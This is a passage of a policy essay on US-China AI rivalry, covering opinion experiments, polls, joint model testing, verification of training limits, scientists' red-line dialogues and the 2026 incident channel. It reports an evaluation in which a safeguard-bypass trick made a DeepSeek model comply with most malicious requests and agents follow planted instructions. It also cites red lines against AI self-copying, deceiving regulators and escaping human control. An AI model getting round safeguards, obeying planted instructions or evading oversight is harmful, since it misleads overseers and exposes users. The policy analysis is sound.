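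Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the race. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Perhaps executives sincerely believe in the race and disagree about tactics. But the idea of a race may also be flexible enough to justify whatever a company already wants. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are true believers. It also has ties to this debate, since its main funder paid for work at two research institutions that influenced Biden's policy on chips.

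A safety agreement between the two governments would be a fair test of the companies' reply. If a firm objects to safety rules because they bind only Americans, it should welcome the same rules for its Chinese competitors, provided that someone can check compliance.

### Experiments on what people read

Most of this dispute assumes that descriptions change what people want. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested that assumption for AI in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All the respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly divided them into four groups. One read nothing more, and each of the others read a short news article.

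| Article | Main point | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-nationalist | The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| Risks of an arms race | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely | Elon Musk |
| One common humanity | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking |

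Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The second statement included common safety standards as an example, so it comes close to the agreements at issue here.

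On average, people agreed weakly both with more military investment and with cooperation. Their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so many evidently saw no contradiction between them. Only the article on the risks of an arms race had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent but did not clearly raise support for cooperation. The article quoting Hawking described the same danger and had no clear effect. Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking, or the Hawking article's appeal to humanity may have distracted readers from its warning.

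The small effects may partly reflect the size of the survey. Suppose that opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly divided, and that a researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups at the usual standard of significance. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 3.92 / d²

Reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points requires about 1,570 people in each group. With about 500 in each, a survey like this one would often miss a difference smaller than nine points. Zhang and Dafoe measured agreement on a scale, which is somewhat more sensitive, but an article could still have shifted the views of a few per cent of respondents undetected.

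Their design also limits what the results can show about frames. Even the comparison group read that an arms race was beginning, so the results can't show how the idea of a race affects opinion. None of the articles, as summarised, was about democracy or communism. *Additional data analysis results* does rule out the concern that the articles changed how many people had no opinion on the investment statement, since that share was between 12 and 14 per cent in every group.

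In a separate question that bears more directly on ideology, respondents estimated how likely the two countries were to cooperate on various AI problems. The highest estimate, 48 per cent, was for making AI act in line with human values. The lowest, 40 per cent, was for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties, where the two political systems differ most. Respondents seem to have noticed this difference without thinking it ruled out cooperation, even on surveillance.

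### Experiments on Chinese messages, power and trade

Other experiments concern trade and investment, so they are only a rough guide to AI. The closest to China's language of shared benefit is in Lin and Ralston's *The Elusive Consensus* (2026). In December 2022 they surveyed 1,931 members of the American public and 1,270 foreign policy experts, including 255 people who had held senior government posts. Everyone read that China's foreign minister had called worries about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, overstated. Some then read one of three reasons: that China was cancelling and restructuring African countries' debts, that the programme benefited everybody, including the United States if it joined, or that criticism of China was hypocritical because Americans also invested in Africa.

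Respondents rated the threat from the programme on a scale from 0 to 6. The news about debt lowered the rating by half a point among think tank researchers. The promise of mutual gains lowered it by about the same amount among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts. The complaint about hypocrisy raised it by about a quarter of a point among both policymakers and the public. Lin and Ralston suggest that when China demands fairness, people who do not regard it as an equal think it is demanding more than it deserves.

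If that holds for AI, the *Qiushi* essay might reassure some American experts and annoy American officials. Its reference to a shared danger resembles the appeal to mutual gains, and its passage on export controls and exclusive clubs resembles the complaint about hypocrisy. The results for groups of experts are less reliable than the others, however, because comparing many small groups will produce some differences by chance.

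The effect of rank is clearer. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022), in *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, ran matching experiments in both countries in the winter of 2020–21, with 4,394 participants according to their slides, *Power and Cooperation* (2022). Participants saw a forecast of their country's economy growing or declining relative to a trading partner, then said whether they supported a trade agreement with that partner. The forecast named the rival as the partner for some participants and left the partner unnamed for others.

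Support fell by 43 per cent among Americans who learned that their country was declining relative to the unnamed partner, and by 18 per cent among Chinese respondents in the same position. When the forecast showed the United States declining relative to China, American support fell by 86 per cent. Support fell by 28 per cent even among Chinese respondents who learned that their country was rising relative to the United States. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that concern about unequal gains drives opposition to cooperation, and they repeated the main finding in *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation* (2024).

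These results support the idea that positional language can make cooperation less popular, but they do not rule out that ideology does too. Naming China or the United States reminds people of a political system, a military and a trade war as well as an economy, and any of these could have caused the extra fall in support.

A security frame can have the opposite effect. *Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists?* (Bulman, 2022) studied American support for the tariffs Trump imposed on China from 2018. By late 2021, Americans who thought a new Cold War had begun, and those who feared a conflict with China, had become more opposed to the tariffs. They seem to have regarded trade as a way to prevent war. In an experiment, a text arguing that trade reduces the risk of conflict lowered support for the trade war overall, but had no effect on people already worried about security. Bulman infers that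 these people had already accepted the argument.

The correlation between Cold War beliefs and tariffs does not prove that hearing about a new Cold War would change anyone's view. It does fit Zhang and Dafoe's finding that the one effective article was about the danger of war, and the effect of the Cuban missile crisis on Kennedy and Khrushchev. People can want arms because they fear a rival, but the fear of going to war with it can make them want restraint.

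Messages may also stop working once people have heard them often enough. *Framing Foreign Aid*, a study of 2,959 people in China, tested three arguments for foreign aid used by the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper: economic benefits, political gains and humanitarian duty. Support for aid was already high, and on average the arguments did not change it. Americans who have read for years that they must beat China may be just as hard to persuade with one more article, however it describes the rivalry.

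No published experiment seems to have directly compared ideological and positional descriptions of the AI rivalry. Such an experiment would need to show every group the same proposed agreement and change only the reason given for the rivalry. One group would read that China wants its political system to prevail, another that it wants to overtake the United States, and a third would read neither. Researchers would also need to ask separately about inspections, joint testing and incident warnings, because a description that lowers trust should reduce support for warnings most. Until someone runs this experiment in both countries, claims that one description is worse for safety agreements depend on indirect evidence.

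### What polls can show

Recent polls suggest that Americans want to lead in AI without giving up much for it. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34 per cent said it was somewhat important. Only 12 per cent thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36 per cent thought China was more advanced.

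The public had looked keener on American leadership in AI a year earlier. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. The two surveys used different answer scales, so this is weak evidence of a change. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. That worry probably reflects what they already think of China, which a new description of AI might not change.

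The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) separates positional from ideological goals better than the surveys about AI do, but its pollsters asked 2,148 adults in July 2025 about relations with China in general, not AI specifically. The table shows its results beside those of Pew Research Center, which counts people who lean towards a party as supporters of that party.

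| Share of Americans who | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call US leadership in AI extremely or very important (2026) | 43% | 54% | 34% |
| Call keeping the US edge in technology very important (2025) | 58% | 68% | 57% |
| Call promoting human rights and democracy in China very important (2025) | 38% | 30% | 53% |
| Prefer friendly cooperation and engagement with China (2025) | 53% | 33% | 66% |

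Americans care more about keeping ahead of China than about changing its politics. Democrats are much more likely than Republicans both to want to promote democracy in China and to favour cooperation with it. Ordinary voters, at least, can therefore hold an ideological goal and still want to cooperate. Trump may explain part of the pattern, since many Democrats might favour whatever his China policy seems to oppose. Overall support for cooperation rose from 40 to 53 per cent in one year, and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs attributes part of the rise to his tariffs.

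In polls that make people choose between AI safety and staying ahead in the race, most tend to choose safety. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' organisations that wants tighter rules. Neither poll covered an agreement with China, and voters who want stricter American rules may not want an agreement that lets in Chinese inspectors.

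People in the two leading countries are also less interested in international AI rules than people elsewhere. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred an international approach to regulating AI, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. Yet in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, 90 per cent of Chinese respondents wanted their country to play an active role in world affairs, while 60 per cent of Americans wanted the same of theirs. Chinese people may prefer national AI rules because they trust their government to write them, or because they suspect that other countries would dominate any international body.

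Polls provide little information about the people who negotiate. In Lin and Ralston's survey, former policymakers rated the Chinese programme between 0.8 and 1.1 points more threatening than the other groups did, and none of the Chinese messages seemed to reassure them as a group. An agreement could therefore be popular and still fail because officials distrust it. A president can also fear a few hostile senators more than he values a favourable majority, as Johnson did when he kept his distance from Pugwash. China's leaders do not face competitive elections.

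Leaders may change position for reasons that surveys don't measure. Trump's July 2025 plan promised dominance, but in November 2026 he said that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI. We can't tell whether public opinion, fear of an accident or hope of a trade deal persuaded him without the meeting notes and his officials' advice, which will probably stay secret for years.

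## Testing and verifying AI models between rivals

Governments that test AI models for dangerous behaviour have to decide whether to test them jointly with China. Since 2023, most Western governments have been willing to discuss the dangers with Chinese officials but have kept them out of the testing.

### Who was invited

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and invited China. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation because she thought Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak thought a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. China attended and joined the United States in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control.

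On the second day, a smaller group of governments that the hosts considered like-minded discussed with AI companies how to test models before release. China was not in that group. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China did not join the governments' statement, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' safety pledges (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*).

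That November, governments with their own AI safety institutes formed an international network. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list does not follow political systems exactly, since one party has governed Singapore since 1959. China had no equivalent institute when the network began. Its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the association mainly represented China in international discussions and did not seem set up to test models itself. China may have been left out because of ideology, military alliances or the lack of a testing body to invite.

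American officials became more openly hostile in February 2025, when Vice-President JD Vance said at the Paris summit that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety." He warned other governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes would put their information infrastructure under foreign control. His examples were cheap surveillance cameras and telephone equipment, not joint testing. China signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

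Officials then used the word "safety" less. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, but Paris held an AI Action Summit and India held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The institutes' network also dropped the word after a meeting in San Diego, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suited the Trump administration, which disliked talk of safety, and the United States stayed in the network. But the network still has the same ten members, so the new name has not brought China in.

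In 2026 the network's members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice, which explains how to choose benchmarks, compare results between laboratories and get a model to perform at its best during a test. Because the network published the guidance, Chinese testers can use it too. Exclusion from the network therefore limits their access to models and unpublished tests more than their access to general methods.

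China has meanwhile built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which began with 29 signatories in July 2026 and had 38 a month later, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. If governments have to choose, testers in the two camps will have fewer reasons to make their results comparable.

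### Politics inside the tests

Chinese and American officials both include political content in their assessments of AI. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Under a 2024 standard, developers test for this by drawing at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000, and they pass if at least 90 per cent of the answers are acceptable. The rules do not apply to models that a laboratory uses only for its own research, though a loss of control could begin there.

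The American government's July 2025 AI Action Plan told officials to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. That September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American safety institute, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It reported three results of very different kinds:

- With a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests. The American models used for comparison complied with 8 per cent.
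- Software agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

A Chinese regulator should worry about the results on malicious requests and planted instructions, because Chinese companies and citizens use these models too. The regulator could not treat the result on party narratives as a defect, since a model that contradicted the party might break Chinese law. An American buyer has good reason to want that result, but publishing it with the security results gives Chinese officials an easy excuse to dismiss the whole evaluation as propaganda.

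Political rules can also affect how testers look for physical dangers. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), classed hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as illegal content. Such a test checks whether a model refuses to produce forbidden text. American officials under President Biden wanted to know how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than the internet already could. The two methods can give different results for the same model. A model that always refuses would pass the Chinese test, but it might still be dangerous if its developer released the weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because anyone who downloaded them could train the refusals away. Many leading Chinese developers release their weights.

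### What 44 policy documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which China and the United States already agreed. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, standards, draft laws and company reports. They left out international declarations to see what each side told its own public. Researchers fluent in both languages marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two of them separately graded how far the countries agreed on each subject, then settled any differences by discussion. This table shows the main results.

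| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Systems that users cannot understand; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Bias; weak cybersecurity; dangerous capabilities | Evaluations; simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing |
| Weak | Privacy | Disclosure; liability; limits on data and computing power |

The two political systems differ most on privacy, and Americans in the 2018 survey thought cooperation least likely on a closely related subject. But ideology does not obviously explain the weak agreement on liability or disclosure, and the strong agreement on reliability suggests that a one-party state and a democracy can want the same thing from a product.

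The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities includes some large differences between the two sides. Both mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards removed its reference to them from a later draft. Fears that a model might copy itself or escape human control appeared in a few Chinese documents but were much more common in American ones.

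The study is a limited guide to the present. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive agencies, many of them from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has revoked. The study also compared what officials and companies wrote, not what testers did, and it did not measure how consistently different readers would mark the same passage. Chinese concern about loss of control has grown since 2024, as the *Qiushi* essay shows, but Chinese testing may be changing more slowly. Chinese authorities began building a national safety benchmark in July 2026, and the concerns mentioned in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) were data leaks and false answers.

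### Which tests rivals could share

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss national security risks, such as criminals stealing a powerful model, and leave ordinary product safety to standards bodies. Some risks that worry both governments create more common interest than others. Werbach (2025) notes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that many dangerous uses of AI, including cyberattacks, also have military or intelligence value. Each government wants to stop criminals from using AI to break into computers, but neither is likely to stop doing so itself. The governments have more common interest in preventing models that no one can control, because neither has a comparable use for them.

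*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the security risks of joint safety research. It considers four risks. The research might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other national secrets, or let the rival plant hidden weaknesses in shared tools. The worry about more powerful AI comes partly from experience, because training models on human feedback, which was meant to make them behave better, also made them more useful.

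Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could cooperate most easily on research into verifying claims about AI systems and on writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Protocols are easier because they mostly record what both sides already know. They judged shared infrastructure harder because computers bought for safety research can train dangerous models, and a partner could tamper with common software. They also judged joint evaluations harder because the techniques testers use to draw out a model's best performance can improve the rival's models. These are the judgements of 22 researchers, and the two governments have not yet tried most of these arrangements.

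Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals avoid exposing secrets by evaluating subjects such as false or biased content. That works for false answers about medicine or arithmetic, but not for history and politics, where Chinese and American officials disagree about what is false. The table sorts possible subjects by whether evaluating them could expose secrets and whether the two sides disagree about them.

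| Subject of a shared test | Would officials disagree about the right result? | What could the test give away? |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | Yes | Little |
| Reliability in ordinary tasks | Rarely | Little |
| Loss of human control | Rarely | Ways of drawing out a model's abilities |
| Help with biological weapons | Rarely | Knowledge of how to make them |
| Help with cyberattacks | Rarely, when criminals are the attackers | Weak points in each side's own networks |

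The tests that matter most for safety are politically easier to agree on than tests of political content, but harder to share because they involve secrets. Less ideological language would help with the disagreement about content but do little about the secrecy.

Secrecy also limits cooperation between friendly countries. Canada's institute, writing for the other members of the network, argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold material on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement to stress-test each other's public models, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82*. If two companies in the same country find such an agreement hard to reach, China's political system cannot be the only reason joint testing is difficult.

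Analysts differ on how much the United States and China should share. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers methods of testing for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control, among the most valuable things the two countries could exchange. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but warns that even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up. RAND sees less risk in comparing frameworks for managing AI risks, and the two governments' 2026 plan to exchange testing practices involves a similar level of sharing.

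### What verifying an agreement would involve

Governments can exchange testing methods without promising anything, but if they agreed to limit AI development, each would need to know whether the other was complying. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training. They make verification central because the two governments do not trust each other. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

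**Counting chips.** The largest models need so many specialised chips that a government could start by finding out where they are. The number of chips, N, that a training run needs is

N = C / (r × t)

where C is the total number of calculations, r is the number each chip performs per second and t is the length of the run in seconds. Biden's order required developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, finishing such a run in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and inspectors can count them to within 1 per cent. It could still hide 10,000, enough to complete the run in about 290 days. Hidden chips scattered over many small sites would work less efficiently, so the real danger is somewhat smaller.

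A count of a country's chips gives a rival a measure of that country's military and economic potential and a list of sites to attack or sabotage. A count of China's chips would also show how many American chips had arrived despite export controls and how well China's own chip factories were doing.

**Checking training runs.** A developer could regularly save sealed copies of a model during training, along with a record of the data and instructions used between them. Inspectors would pick some of these intervals at random, repeat the calculations and see whether they got the same model. If the developer falsified a share f of the intervals, the chance that inspectors catch at least one false interval by repeating n of them is

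1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the records are falsified, 60 checks catch the developer about 95 per cent of the time, but if only 1 per cent are falsified, the same detection rate requires about 300 checks. The method depends on comparing records, so it cannot detect a run that the developer never declared.

Inspectors need the training data and the model itself to repeat the calculations, and these are among a company's most valuable secrets. The two sides could do the work on a sealed computer that reports only whether the results match. But both would have to trust that computer, and American and Chinese officials could each suspect the other country's chips of containing hidden weaknesses.

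Inspectors in a data centre could confirm that the declared chips are there and look for undeclared connections between them. Bucknall and colleagues warn that they might also learn about the hardware's vulnerabilities and the building's security systems. The inspectors at Votkinsk stayed outside the missile factory and measured what left it. Data centre inspectors might similarly monitor chip deliveries and electricity use from the gate. That would expose less about the hardware and security, but it would also provide less evidence of what the chips were computing.

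A government might want to know whether a rival's model can help make a weapon, but the rival refuses to hand over the model and the government refuses to disclose its test questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private. In principle, such an environment could also protect the model and release only a pass or a fail. Even then, a fail may reveal to the government that the rival's model has useful military abilities.

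Researchers disagree about how close these methods are to use. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) groups the methods by whether they rely on oversight, proof or infrastructure, and finds that their maturity varies. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who does not claim to be an expert, thinks the technical tools are not ready. On this view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could reopen once the tools improved.

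### What better language could not fix

Several of these difficulties would remain even if both governments stopped criticising each other's political systems. Inspectors would still learn things of military value, and this trade-off between transparency and security limits arms agreements of every kind. Both countries would have places to hide chips. Developers would also keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, so any fixed limit on it would become less effective over time.

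Definitions would still cause disputes. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws lessons for AI from nuclear verification and calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)." The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over how far one missile could fly. An AI agreement would have to define a training run, for example, including whether months of small adjustments to a finished model count as part of it.

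A limit can also favour the country that is ahead. Dario Amodei, who in 2024 wanted a group of allied countries to outpace authoritarian rivals, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" in September 2026 and said it would require cooperation with China. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, as saying that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms and that AI was a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. Amodei was now describing a shared danger rather than a contest between systems, but his proposal would still have meant China slowing down while it was behind. Beijing released an updated framework on AI risks at about the same time, so its lack of interest in the pause did not mean it saw no danger.

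Language could matter more to whether officials prepare for an agreement. Panda recommends doing the technical work even when an agreement looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange between American and Chinese verification experts. Politicians who denounce all such contact make that work harder to fund. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the United States can have a security interest in AI safety without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. Those politicians could use this argument to support the work without softening their view of China.

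### When states help a rival to be safe

States sometimes help rivals prevent accidents as well as checking their promises. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied such help with nuclear safety technology, including permissive action links. These are locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s but did not share the technology with China in the 1990s.

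Ideological hostility does not explain this difference. The Soviet Union of the early 1960s was a declared enemy of the American system, while Americans in the 1990s were trading with China and encouraging its reforms. Ding stresses how complex the technology was and how well American scientists knew their foreign counterparts. The early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing anything important about their weapons. Later locks were closely tied to a weapon's design, and engineers could not write down everything they knew about them. Engineers from both countries would have had to work together, which requires trust built over years.

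Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the United States and China began to cooperate on science after their political opening in the early 1970s, and later on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. Exchanges on nuclear security ran from 1994 to 1999, when American accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage ended them. The countries opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but competition between them has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. NTI still brings experts from both countries together at the centre, most recently in July 2026.

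Ding's cases are few, and the United States may have helped Moscow mainly because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have directly threatened American cities. His argument is still useful for AI. A safety method that someone can describe in a paper is like the early locks, and a government can help its rival by publishing it. Securing a model against theft, or finding out everything it can do, depends more on practical experience. To share that experience, American and Chinese specialists would have to work side by side for a long time, and accusations of spying have ended that kind of contact before.

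### The scientists' dialogues on AI

Some AI researchers have begun to build such contacts, as the Pugwash scientists did. The main series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, first met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, where participants called for coordinated global action. Participants in the series have included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist in Beijing. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines for AI systems, such as not copying or improving themselves without human approval, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks or deceiving their regulators. They discussed verification in Venice that September.

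The red lines cover dangers that neither government wants and leave out political content, so participants living under very different political systems could agree on them without agreeing about democracy or censorship. But the participants were not negotiating for their governments, and naming a red line is much easier than deciding how to detect that a model has crossed it.

It is hard to find a government decision that clearly came from the dialogues. Two months after the Beijing meeting, companies at the Seoul summit, including Zhipu, promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks become unacceptable. These thresholds resemble the red lines, but American and British developers had already been working on similar policies. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their governments had held official talks on AI in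 Geneva, so the scientists may have contributed little. The two governments have not adopted the red lines as commitments to each other.

The scientists may have had more influence on what specialists in both countries consider reasonable to discuss. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, published the verification study by Shih and colleagues. Shih's co-authors include Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge critic of the race story, along with several Chinese scholars. Ó hÉigeartaigh also chairs an international network of scholars with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Liu Chao Lab's *Professor Chao Liu Joins the International Research Network*. Chinese and Western researchers are now writing jointly about how each country could check the other's AI, while their governments have agreed only to warn each other of incidents.

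Shih and colleagues say that practical arrangements will need further testing and the involvement of public authorities and companies. The test ban talks support doing some of that testing jointly. The experts of 1958 soon quarrelled over new American data, but the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 helped the governments settle their rules. Researchers could run a similar experiment with a small AI model trained for the purpose, with each side trying to cheat while the other tries to catch it. Both governments would learn how often the methods fail, without having to reveal a valuable model.

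## The US-China government talks on AI and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI since 2024, separately from the scientists' dialogues. The talks began under President Biden, who described the contest with China as democracy against autocracy, and resumed under President Trump, who described it as a race for dominance. If either description ruled out agreement, the talks under that president should have produced nothing.

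### From Geneva to Lima

Scholars from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington began discussing AI and international security in 2019, with officials listening in, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks when they met in California in November 2023. At a press conference afterward, Biden repeated his view that Xi was a dictator, and China's foreign ministry protested. The talks still took place in Geneva in May 2024.

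The Geneva meeting covered the risks of military AI, among other subjects, and produced no commitments. American officials said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

In November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi met in Lima, Peru. Both governments then said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of them, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make that decision, and it included no way to check that they were keeping it. It also covered only the decision, so a president might keep full control of a launch and still rely on an AI system for the warning that prompted it.

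### A pause, then a return through trade

The talks stopped for a while after Biden left office, according to Huxiu. In 2025 President Donald Trump escalated a trade war with China, and China responded to his tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. By then Trump's officials were also talking about AI dominance. It is hard to say whether the language or the tariffs did more to keep the two sides apart, because they came at the same time.

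Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. By 21 July, however, Reuters was reporting plans for official talks on AI (Asia Times, 2026).

On 20 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, for eight hours at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. Bessent called the talks "very successful," according to *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (CNA, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).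 Six days later, as Xi's visit to Washington ended, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

Huxiu points out that the State Department would customarily handle such a subject, and infers that Washington sees AI accidents as a danger to markets and supply chains. China's commerce ministry described the New York session as the first formal AI talks within the two countries' trade consultations. A collapse in trade relations could therefore end the AI talks too, but trade is also the subject on which the two governments have the strongest reasons to keep meeting.

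### Two versions of the September agreement

Each government published its own account of the agreement. The table compares the White House wording, as Stan reports it, with the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
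|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning line | Channel for SI incidents | Channel for AI incidents |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported, but Chinese officials kept writing "AI." According to Huxiu, when China's foreign ministry was asked about the American term, it said only that it respected the term. The White House had apparently presented Chinese politeness as agreement.

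The two names could lead to a dispute over which incidents to report. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but many researchers reserve it for systems far more capable than people. An American official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing mistake by an ordinary chatbot could argue that it was not an SI incident, even though it would clearly count as an AI incident under Beijing's text.

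The accounts differ on the agenda as well. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover testing before release and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list these subjects. Chinese officials may have privately agreed to discuss them, or Bessent may have been describing what the Americans hoped to cover.

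### Has Beijing confirmed the November agreement?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave the scope of the commitment unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes," then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions," and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

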